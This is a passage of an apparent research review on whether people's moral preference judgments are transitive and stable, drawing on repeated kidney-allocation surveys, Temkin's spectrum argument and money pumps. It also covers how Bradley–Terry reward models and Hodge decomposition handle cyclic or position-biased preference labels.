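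The other three studies used a matching task, in which people supply a number that would make two options equally good. For example, someone might say that a direct killing must save 12 people to be as acceptable as an indirect killing that saves three. If the direct killing saves 20, the answer implies that it is the better option. Participants favoured the direct killing more often in matching than in choosing or rating. The researchers report that how prone people were to these reversals correlated with their scores on Faith in Intuition, a questionnaire about how much people trust their intuition.

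In ordinary chat data, results from different tasks seem to match more closely. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference in the direct comparison. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Annotators saw both responses while rating each one, so this did not fully test separate evaluation.

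The wording of a comparison can also change from "which is better?" to "which is worse?" In a model with one score per option, this only reverses the sign, so the share of people who call x better and the share who call x worse must add up to 100%. People's answers might not fit this pattern. Suppose x is an act with a very good result and a very bad one, and y is an act with mild effects. People asked which act is better might notice the good result of x, and people asked which is worse might notice the bad one, so a majority could choose x in both cases.

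No study seems to have directly tested whether people judge moral pairs consistently when asked which option is worse instead of which is better, although moral datasets use both wordings. Thurstone and YouGov asked people which wrong was more serious, whereas the kidney surveys asked who should receive a transplant. The disease and nuclear accident questions show that describing the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved can change people's choices, so reversing the question may also change them. A survey could test this by giving each wording to a random half of its participants. Without such a test, researchers who combine the two kinds of data by reversing the labels in one of them are assuming that the two questions produce opposite answers.

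### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people the same questions over two weeks about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 choices each. The first study recruited 30 people and described each patient by the years of life a transplant would add, child dependents, drinking and past crimes. The second recruited 82 people and used years of life, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. The researchers analysed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

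The same six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. To stop people recognising them, the researchers randomly changed which patient was on the left and the order of the features. They designed three pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In the pair with the most evenly divided choices, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work.

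| Repeated pairs | How answers divided | Answers matching the person's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| First study, three easy pairs | at least 99% to 1% | about 99% |
| First study, controversial pair | 59% to 41% | 89.7% |
| Second study, three easy pairs | at least 99% to 1% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Second study, controversial pair 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Second study, controversial pair 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
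| Second study, controversial pair 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

The researchers also expected the other two pairs in the first study to be controversial, but about 92% of answers favoured the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues put the overall rate of changed answers on controversial pairs at about 10–18%. For the four pairs in the table that divided people, it was between 10% and 14%. On some controversial pairs, a few people chose each patient about equally often, while others never changed their answer. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

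These rates compare each answer with the person's most common choice, so two answers picked at random disagree more often. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time. After allowing for differences between participants, the average rate of disagreement between two answers is about 20% for the controversial pairs in the second study.

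On the most evenly divided pair, people split 53% to 47% but repeated their own usual choice 86% of the time. Most of the division must therefore come from people with fairly steady and opposite views, rather than from people who have no idea which patient to choose. Pooled data can't separate these explanations, because both can produce a nearly even split.

### Why do the answers change?

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their choices. When the researchers looked only at slower answers, stability did not improve. On the controversial pairs in the second study, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they didn't. That study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so they rarely noticed a slip. The number of differences between the patients wasn't a good explanation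 either. One easy pair differed on all five features, just like the controversial ones, and choices on it were still 99% stable.

Difficulty was a better predictor. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On the controversial pairs, the correlation between this gap and stability was 0.43. The model predicts this relationship, since a small difference in scores gives each option a substantial chance of being chosen. This is a problem for data collection because people change their answers most often on close decisions, which reveal the most about where they draw the line.

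One weakness is that the repeated pairs were also used to fit the model. If someone keeps changing their answer to a pair, the fitted gap for that pair will tend to shrink. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this by estimating difficulty only from pairs they hadn't repeated, and still found that people were less stable on harder decisions.

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people changed how they weighed the patients' features. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. When they used random forests, a common type of model, the models from two of a person's sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable with only 60 answers per session, so for comparison the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule. The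 models of these simulated people made the same prediction about 88% of the time.

The researchers take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change their way of deciding, but random errors would also make the models differ, and the simulated people made none. Models of different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This small difference understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so were less affected by noise.

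People also change their answers to other moral questions when asked again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then asked again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so reordering can't explain the changes. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not" (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma). Another 11% moved onto or away from the neutral midpoint.

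Few of these changes seem to have come from careful reflection. When 241 participants returned for a third session, those who had crossed the midpoint before were more likely to cross it again. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they accounted for 19% of the crossings between the first two sessions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some of the instability may be measurement error, because people may take a real decision more seriously than a survey question.

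Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version of the kidney study, with eight features per patient and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the pair. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). The error rate of a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people stable in both respects. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random answers.

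People who gave stable answers to the repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out which features mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes caused by reflection, but developers can't distinguish the two from choices alone.

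### Position bias or a change of mind?

Reshuffling the sides makes a repeated pair harder to recognise, but it also mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of position. Suppose two people have no preference between a pair of patients. One tosses a coin each time, and the other always picks the patient on the left. If the sides vary at random, each person will choose each patient about half the time. Their stability scores will look the same, even though the second person always follows a rule.

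To separate these cases, researchers need to record which side each option appears on and compare how often a person chooses x when it is on the left and when it is on the right. The difference estimates the position bias, b. Checking whether people change their answers more often after a swap is a less sensitive test. If someone chooses x 60% of the time on the left and 40% on the right, two answers differ 48% of the time when the sides stay the same and 52% when they swap. A 20-point position bias therefore adds only four points to the rate of changed answers.

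The order of someone's answers over time also helps distinguish a lasting change of mind from noise. Someone who chooses x in the first five sessions and y in the next five has probably changed their view, whereas noise is more likely if the same ten answers are scattered. Both patterns give the same stability score of 50%. Reshuffling the features makes the answers harder to interpret, because some people may give more weight to whatever is at the top of the list.

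Changes over time would be harder to detect if they affected many people in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could alter what annotators prefer. For example, people who spend weeks reading distressing material might come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional reassurance. If p₀ is the usual chance of choosing one type of reply, f the share of labels that people give in the altered state, and δ the resulting change in that chance, the average becomes

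$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by three points, no matter how many labels the company collects. Correlations between annotators make the average less precise, but even independent annotators would produce the same shift if the conditions affected them in the same direction.

The idea that annotators' preferences drift as they see more distressing material is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate it with invented numbers, and most of their evidence about working conditions comes from content moderation, not preference comparisons. They propose checking for this drift after accounting for changes in topics and instructions. For the most direct test, the companies that collect preference data would need to provide each annotator's history.

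### How many cycles could noise produce?

People whose preferences contain no cycles can still give circular answers by mistake, and the rate at which they change their answers to repeated pairs predicts how often. Someone with a strict ranking of three options who gets each pair wrong with probability ε gives circular answers with probability ε(1 − ε), or 9% of the time if they get one pair in ten wrong. Their two answers to the same pair differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is twice as high. If people change their answers 20% of the time, as they did on the controversial kidney pairs, noise alone should make about 10% of triples circular. In the original kidney survey, which had 56 triples, that would be five or six per person. The true number from noise is probably lower, because many of those pairs were easier.

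Error rates need to be measured on the same pairs as the claimed cycle. If people choose wrongly 14% of the time between neighbouring options but only 0.5% of the time between the best and worst, noise alone makes about 2% of triples circular, so a 5% rate of cycles would be surprisingly high. The same 5% would be unremarkable if all three choices were close.

The same calculation applies to the health-rationing experiment, in which 40.5% of participants had at least one cycle among five groups of patients. That experiment took the majority of three answers for each pair, which would reduce an error rate of 14% to about 5%. At that rate, 27% of people with a consistent ranking would still show at least one cycle across the ten pairs. Errors could therefore explain many of the cycles, but they could explain the cycles' direction only if most of them fell on pairs of neighbouring groups. If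 errors were spread evenly across the pairs, most of the resulting cycles among people who rank the sicker groups higher would run in the opposite direction to the one the similarity heuristic predicts.

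## Is an intransitive moral judgment always a mistake?

Many intransitive answers are slips, but some people repeat the same cycle when asked again, and a few philosophers argue that such answers could be correct. If they are right, a reward model that fits moral judgments to a single ranking discards something true. If every moral cycle contains a mistake, the model corrects the data as long as it reverses the mistaken judgment.

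### The spectrum argument

The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised the first argument of this kind in 1993, and Larry Temkin has developed it since. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), Temkin starts from two questions he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it is better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is which of two very long lives is better. One has 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, followed by a pill that erases the memory of the torture. The other has 16 bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that well over 95% of people choose the shorter pain in the first question and the life without torture in the second, however long the lives are.

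Together with transitivity, these answers lead to a contradiction:

1. Start with a life that includes two years of torture.
2. Compare it with a life in which the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long. By the first answer, the original life is better.
3. Repeat the step. Each life is better than the next one in the sequence.
4. Stop when the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month, spread over an enormous length of time.
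5. By transitivity, the first life is better than the last. By the second answer, it is much worse.

Temkin notes that the argument also works with many people alive at once instead of one person who lives for a very long time. Suppose we start with one person being tortured, and each step makes the harm 10% less severe but doubles the number of people who suffer it. Every step seems to make things worse, since severity multiplied by the number of sufferers rises by 80%. After 66 steps, about 74 billion billion people suffer a harm about a thousandth as severe. Yet most people would rather have that many people each get a mosquito bite than have one person tortured.

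The argument works only if the sequence reaches the mild end. In 2003, Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that it might never get there, just as Achilles never catches the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. If severity starts at 100 and each step halves its distance from 10, the harm keeps getting milder but never becomes trivial. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, answers that every drop in severity can be the same size, so a finite number of steps is enough. The objection also requires infinitely many levels of pain that people can tell apart, which is implausible.

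Temkin used to conclude that "better than" isn't transitive. He now claims only that three attractive principles can't all be true: transitivity, the principle behind the answers about neighbouring pains, and the principle that no amount of trivial harm is as bad as torture. He accepts that he has to give one up, but can't bear to lose any of them. In *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), Kagan agrees that the principles conflict, but says that only one of Temkin's examples, which involves infinity, tempts him to give up transitivity.

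### Different considerations for different pairs

Temkin argues that the intransitivity arises because people use different criteria for different pairs. When comparing neighbouring outcomes, they roughly multiply the severity of a pain by its duration. When comparing the first and last outcomes in the sequence, they ask whether the harm would seriously damage someone's life. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) adds that other respected principles, including John Rawls's principles of justice, also apply only to some comparisons.

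This reflects a disagreement about what makes an outcome good. On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on what the outcome contains, so in principle a number or range of numbers can represent how good it is. This is close to the assumption that a score u(x) exists. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter in judging an outcome depend on which alternative it is compared with. There may then be a correct strength of preference v(x,y) for each pair, but no set of scores that reproduces all of these preferences.

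Cycles could arise even if the same considerations mattered in every comparison. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail when values have several dimensions that don't simply add up, even if those values never change with context. In the additive difference model, for example, suppose that at each step the rise in numbers counts for 1.5 and the fall in severity for 1, so each step makes things worse. If the importance of a difference in severity is proportional to its square, then over two steps the rise in numbers counts for 3 and the fall in severity for 4, which makes the third outcome better than the first. Rachels (1998) relies on a related idea, that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind and not just in degree.

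### The logic of "better"

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, calls transitivity "a fact of logic". If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A must be taller than C, and Broome thinks the same holds for the comparative of any property. The philosophy blog Fake Nous gives a reason: if "better than" means "has a higher degree of goodness than", it should be transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. On this view, anyone who calls A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A has made a mistake or is using "better" in another sense.

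Temkin accepts that people can define "better" as transitive. But he is interested in whether there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to that comparison, and he argues that the meaning of a word can't settle whether this relation is transitive. His argument seems right, though it doesn't show that the relation has cycles. It matters for moral labels because annotators who say which of two acts is better may be reporting which one they have most reason to choose from that pair, and the definition of "better" doesn't guarantee that such reports will be transitive across three pairs.

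### Money pumps

Cyclic preferences can also lead people to pay for nothing. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells an example from 1955 in which a dean can offer a new recruit three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth a small loss of salary, but prefers C to A because C's salary is much higher. The recruit holds contract A and pays the dean $20 for each of three exchanges: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The recruit then has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same exchanges again.

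Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that foresight can prevent this. A recruit who knows the dean's plan can see that accepting B would lead to paying for A. Since C is better than ending up with A and less money, the recruit takes C and refuses B.

Other money pumps work even on people who plan ahead. Rabinowicz described an early one in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), and Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, gives a simpler one. The recruit again holds A, and knows that the dean will make up to three offers:

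1. The recruit can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the negotiation.
2. If the recruit doesn't pay, the dean offers B in exchange for A. Accepting B also ends the negotiation.
3. If the recruit refuses B, the dean offers C in exchange for A.

The recruit reasons backwards from the third offer, where they would take C. If they refuse B at the second offer, they will end up with C, and they prefer B, so they would take B. If they refuse to pay at the start, they will therefore end up with B. As long as they prefer A minus $20 to B, they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

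Intransitive preferences can also lead to losses other than money. Suppose a health official has one of the cycles from the rationing experiment and would treat 48 mildly ill patients (A) rather than 27 sicker ones (B), B rather than 19 still sicker ones (C), and C rather than A. If the official would also treat 47 of the patients in A rather than everyone in B, the same three offers would lead the official to leave one patient untreated for no benefit.

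One reply is that such situations are rare and that people can refuse to deal with exploiters. Gustafsson has also proposed a version without an exploiter, in which someone must choose among A, B and C at once and will prefer another option whichever they pick. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, answers that preferences between pairs needn't determine what someone prefers when all three are available. Oscar Horta makes the related argument in *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* that there are several ways to identify the best option in a spectrum, whether or not betterness is transitive.

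Money pumps also concern the preferences people act on, whereas Temkin asks which outcomes are better. A set of true moral judgments could still be costly to act on. The money-pump argument gives a hospital, or the designer of an AI system, a good reason to settle on a consistent policy, but it doesn't prove that any of the original judgments was false.

### Explaining the judgments away

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore try to show that the intransitive judgments come from an unreliable shortcut. They discuss the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle about a woman, whom they call Alice, attached to a machine that gives her a continuous electric current. A dial numbered 0 to 1,000 sets the strength. Once a week, Alice can turn the dial up one notch for $10,000, but she can never turn it back. She can't feel any difference between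 neighbouring notches, so she keeps going, and ends up in so much pain that she would give back all $10 million to return to zero.

Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that if every notch felt exactly like the one before, notch 1,000 would feel like notch 0. At least one notch must therefore make a difference, perhaps by slightly changing how often Alice feels pain. In their example, she feels no discomfort 82% of the time at notch 10 and 81% of the time at notch 11. She should ask whether that one percentage point is worth $10,000. Instead, she uses the similarity heuristic, ignoring the pain because it seems about the same at both notches, and takes the money. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people would revise their preferences once they saw where such choices led.

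If harms and benefits simply add up, Alice must have made a mistake somewhere. The pain at notch 1,000 outweighs $10 million, so each notch, on average, harms her more than $10,000 benefits her. Temkin would deny that comparisons between distant notches have to match the sum of the steps.

*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity* (Voorhoeve, 2007) extends the explanation to the sequence of pains used by Rachels and Temkin. Voorhoeve and colleagues similarly argue from the health-rationing experiment that researchers should discount choices that come from the heuristic, because those choices matched neither the principles participants applied to other pairs nor any standard theory of justice.

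This reply is more convincing for the health experiment than for the spectrum argument. In the spectrum, someone who ignores nothing and multiplies severity by the number of sufferers still reaches the usual verdict on every pair of neighbours. The heuristic may explain why people find those verdicts obvious, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are wrong.

Some utilitarians instead reject the verdict on the two ends, arguing that we shouldn't trust intuitions about such enormous numbers. Temkin replies that no number of people each enjoying one lick of a lollipop could make up for an innocent person's years of agony and slow, lonely death. Few people are willing to deny this, but the intuition also depends on imagining a huge number.

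Robin Hanson makes a more general argument in *Intransitivity Is Invisible* on Overcoming Bias. If one in a million people who look at clouds think they see an alien spaceship, and one in a billion really see one, we can't tell from their reports which sightings are real. Moral intuitions are also noisy, since they vary with culture, with the person and with how someone asks the question. Hanson thinks this noise would produce about as many cycles as we observe even if moral truth were transitive, though he cites no study. Because most moral judgments fit a ranking, he concludes that error is the best explanation for any that don't.

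Random error can't easily explain the spectrum, however. If betterness is transitive, at least one judgment in the cycle is wrong, and if Temkin's estimates are right, nearly everyone gets it wrong in the same way. (His estimates come from asking audiences a general question, not from testing every pair in a sequence.) The cycles in the health experiment also ran mostly in one direction. Hanson could say the errors are systematic, but he would then need to identify the bias, and his argument would depend on a debunking explanation like Voorhoeve and Binmore's. Still, reliably repeating a cycle doesn't show that it is correct, because people can make the same mistake twice.

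Transitivity seems more likely than not to hold for "better", since giving it up has such large consequences and even Temkin no longer claims to have refuted it. But even if it holds, we still have to decide which judgment to change. A utilitarian would change the judgment that compares the two ends of the spectrum, while Voorhoeve and Binmore would have Alice reconsider some of her choices between neighbouring notches. Someone who removes a cycle without choosing between these views may remove the wrong judgment.

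### Answers that only look circular

People can also give circular answers when neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Philosophers detect such cases with the small-improvement test. Suppose a charity can restore the hearing of 100 people or save an endangered language, and neither seems better. If the options were equally good, restoring the hearing of 101 people would be better than saving the language. If it doesn't seem better, the options can't be precisely compared.

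Forced choices can make this look like a cycle. Anyone would rather help 101 people than 100, but suppose a person tosses a coin whenever the language is one of the options. A quarter of the time, they will choose 101 over 100, 100 over the language, and the language over 101. The reverse cycle never occurs, because it would require choosing 100 over 101. So cycles that all run in the same direction aren't enough to show that someone has cyclic preferences.

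Some philosophers think this is what happens in spectrum arguments. Hájek and Rabinowicz consider a sequence in which each population is larger but slightly worse off than the last, ending with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. They suggest that some of these populations are only "almost better" than the one before. The relation "almost better" can form cycles even though "better" can't. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that at least some spectrum arguments arise from vagueness.

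Indifference can fail to be transitive without a cycle of preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers the sweeter cup. Someone who judged by taste alone would be indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefer three lumps to one. This is compatible with a consistent ranking by sweetness in which small differences go unnoticed. But the drinker in the example also prefers less sugar when the taste is the same, which creates a cycle: one lump over two, two over three, and three over one.

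The third possibility is that the available alternatives change what an option means. Levy discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering, but not if it is visiting Rome. If "staying at home and avoiding the mountains" is a different option from "staying at home instead of seeing Rome", his preferences contain no cycle.

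This kind of redescription needs limits. If people could always describe an option differently in each pair, nobody could ever violate transitivity. Gustafsson limits it by treating two outcomes as different only when it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may make such a preference rational, but merely having rejected a different option doesn't.

Some moral rules depend on the alternatives in this way. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends the principle Aggregate Relevant Claims, which explains why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, a person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and the decision-maker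 then satisfies the largest total of claims that count.

For example, suppose a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor:

| Who could be helped | People | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: someone who would otherwise die | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Y: people who would each lose a leg | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Z: people with a week of headaches | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |

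Between X and Y, all the claims count, and the rule selects Y because its total is larger. Between Y and Z, all the claims count again, and the rule selects Z. Between X and Z, the headaches are too minor to count against a death, so the rule selects X. These choices form a cycle, even though the person followed one rule throughout and made no mistake in applying it. If all three options are available, the headaches don't count and the rule selects Y.

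The rule concerns what someone should choose, not which outcome is better, so Broome's argument about the word "better" doesn't refute it. It also gives a moral reason to treat "curing headaches when a life is at stake" and "curing headaches when legs are at stake" as different options, whereas adding a useless option gives no such reason. Hao and Lewis asked people to choose among disaster rescue plans modelled on a set of gambles. With numbers from those gambles, one plan would have a 40% chance of saving 25 people, another a 30% chance of saving 33, and a third a 40% chance of saving only 22. The third plan is plainly worse than the first, but adding a plan like it makes people more likely to choose the better of the two.

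### When the order decides

An order effect is harder to defend than a cycle, because almost nobody thinks that presentation alone should decide a moral question. Someone who defends a cycle stands by three judgments about three different pairs. In an order effect, people answer the same question differently depending on what they read first. The earlier case isn't an option they are giving up, so it can't change what their choice means in the way that a life at stake can.

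An earlier experience sometimes changes the thing a person is judging. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that an electric current may feel different depending on how strong the previous current was. Two different reports about the same setting could then both be accurate, because the pain was different each time. But a written dilemma describes the same events whatever came before it.

The better defence of order effects is that people learn from the earlier case, as Horne and Livengood argued about the trolley experiments. This is plausible when the first case draws attention to a morally relevant fact that people would otherwise have missed in the second. If people are learning, the order should stop mattering once they have seen every case and can reconsider their answers, and any remaining difference would be hard to justify.

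The trolley and shipwreck experiments give this defence limited support, since the order of the cases also affected philosophers who already knew them, and simply telling jurors about the fairer lottery hardly changed their verdicts. Learning also can't justify position bias, because people can read both options before they choose.

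## What does a single score do to cyclic or order-biased judgments?

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to circular judgments turns them into a ranking or a tie, without anyone deciding which judgment was mistaken. The result depends on which pairs people compared and how often they compared them.

### The pair nobody compared

Suppose people compare three ways a chatbot could advise someone whose friend has committed a crime. They choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 70%, whichever option they see first. If they compare each pair equally often, every option wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its log-loss is 0.693, whereas predicting each pair separately would give 0.611.

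A three-way tie is uninformative but fairly harmless. The result is worse if nobody ever compares C with A. The scores then fit the other two pairs perfectly, with A 0.847 above B and B 0.847 above C. The model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The recorded comparisons don't reveal this error, because the loss on them is 0.611, the lowest possible. Only a test on the missing pair would reveal it, since the loss on that pair is 1.355, about twice the loss from predicting 50%.

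Leaving out a different pair gives a different ranking:

| Missing pair | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C | A beats C 84.5% of the time | 30% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 84.5% of the time | 30% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 84.5% of the time | 30% |

So whoever chose the pairs also determined the moral ranking, probably without realising it. Adding a few comparisons of the missing pair doesn't help much. If people compare C with A a tenth as often as the other pairs, the model still predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. If they compare them half as often, it predicts 60%.

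In chat data, most replies are compared with only one other reply, so nearly all possible pairs are missing. The reward model fills in the missing comparisons by giving similar replies similar scores, so the same thing can happen when A, B and C are kinds of reply.

### Separating the scores from the cycle

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, describe a way to measure how much of a set of comparisons a single score can explain. It extends the split into transitive and cyclic parts to data with missing pairs and uneven numbers of comparisons. They treat each strength of preference v(x,y) as a flow between two points in a network, and look for the scores s that come closest to reproducing the flows:

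$$\min_s \sum_{\text{compared pairs}} n_{xy}\Big(v(x,y)-\big(s(x)-s(y)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here n_xy is the number of times people compared x with y. Subtracting the score differences leaves a flow that enters and exits each point at equal rates, so it can only run in loops. This split is called the Hodge decomposition.

For three options, the sum v(A,B) + v(B,C) + v(C,A) gives the strength of the loop. It extends the count of circular triads by measuring how strong each cycle is. The last column below shows how much of the total, in squared strengths, the scores can't explain:

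| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the loop | Circular share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 63% | 58% | 72% | −0.09 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 11% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 | 100% |

The second row is the worked example from the kidney study. In this example, the method gives the same fitted rates as the Bradley–Terry model, but the two fits can differ when the remainder is large.

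Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, but it works only if the data contain loops of comparisons. If nobody compares C with A, the remainder is zero even though the ranking is still wrong. The remainder is also zero in any dataset where each reply is compared with only one other. Someone who checks only triangles can still miss a cycle of four, which occurs when people compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. The decomposition measures these longer loops separately.

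This separation helps show which parts of a ranking to trust. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency is among items ranked close together, so the broad ranking is still sound.

A large remainder can come from random error or from consistent majorities that don't fit the formula, like those in the third row of the table, so its size alone isn't enough to identify the cause. If each figure in the last row came from only 20 answers, the loop's strength of 2.54 would have a standard error of about 0.85.

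In the health-rationing experiment, 79 people chose which groups of patients to treat. About 16% of the squared strength in their majority preferences is circular, though sampling error might account for 6 of those 16 points. The fitted scores rank the groups E, D, C, A, B, from the smallest and sickest group down. This ranking agrees with eight of the ten majority preferences but overrides the preferences for B over C and for C over D. Both are choices between neighbouring groups, where many participants seem to have ignored a small difference in health. The fit overrode these preferences only because the majorities were narrow (54% and 52%), so it does not reliably correct this shortcut, even if it was a mistake. It kept the majority preference for A over B, which probably came from the same shortcut.

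### Position bias and carry-over

Position bias distorts the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose x really scores 0.847 above y, and people favour whichever option they see first by b = 0.5:

| Order on the screen | Share who choose x | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 70.0% | 0.85 |
| Each option first half the time | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| x always first | 79.4% | 1.35 |
| y always first | 58.6% | 0.35 |

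Balancing the order removes most, but not all, of the error. Putting x first raises its share by 9.4 points and putting it second lowers it by 11.4, because the logistic curve flattens towards the extremes, so the average falls slightly below 70%. With b = 1.5, the fitted gap would shrink to 0.52. A balanced order never makes the worse option score higher, but a fixed order can if the worse option always comes first and b is larger than the true gap.

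Position bias can produce the 70% cycle from options that people consider equally good. If A always appears before B, B before C and C before A, then b = 0.847 gives those rates. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the bias, because every preference would reverse when the order was switched.

Carry-over has a similar effect when everyone sees the cases in the same order. If an earlier case adds 0.5 to the preference for x over y, the fitted gap approaches 1.35, and collecting more labels in that order doesn't remove the bias.

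If the sequence varies and the shifts average out to zero, more data can help, but only if it comes from new sessions. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 across sessions. With ten sessions, the standard error from these shifts is about 0.16, however many labels each session contains. With 100 sessions, it falls to 0.05.

### When consistent people form a cycle

Suppose the three members of a hospital committee rank three patients A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each member is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

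A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the nine votes gives the three patients equal scores and has a loss of 0.693, as it did for the 70% cycle. But these votes contain no noise, so anyone told which member was voting could predict every vote.

Pooling people who each have a consistent ranking can't produce the 70% cycle, though. By the triangle inequality, such a pool can produce a cycle with three equal majorities only if each majority is at most two thirds. A cycle with larger majorities implies that some individual answers don't follow a consistent ranking, or that something like position bias has affected them.

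Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, assuming no vote is tied, a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. Here "represent" means only that the option most people prefer in each pair gets the higher score.

A single score cannot reproduce a cycle, because each option would need a higher score than the next, all the way round to itself. If every pair has a majority and there is no cycle, a score that fits always exists. Some option must beat all the others, since otherwise you could keep moving from each option to one that beats it until you returned to an option you had already visited, which would complete a cycle. You can give that option the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. When every pair has a majority, it is also enough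 to check for cycles among three options. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, which makes A, B and C a cycle, or A beats C, which makes A, C and D a cycle.

Liu and colleagues then argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce one. As the number of responses n grows, with at least three labelers, the chance of at least one cycle is no lower than

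$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. They first prove this for labelers who pick a ranking completely at random, an assumption known as impartial culture. It is easy to see why the probability rises so quickly. With three such labelers, any given triple of responses forms a cycle one time in 18. Thirty responses contain ten separate triples, which gives at least a 43% chance of a cycle somewhere. With 300 responses, the chance is at least 99.7%.

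Completely random rankings, known as the impartial culture, are unrealistic. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites an article titled *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. Liu and colleagues therefore extend their result to a model in which each response has a weight. A labeler draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights may differ but must stay between fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

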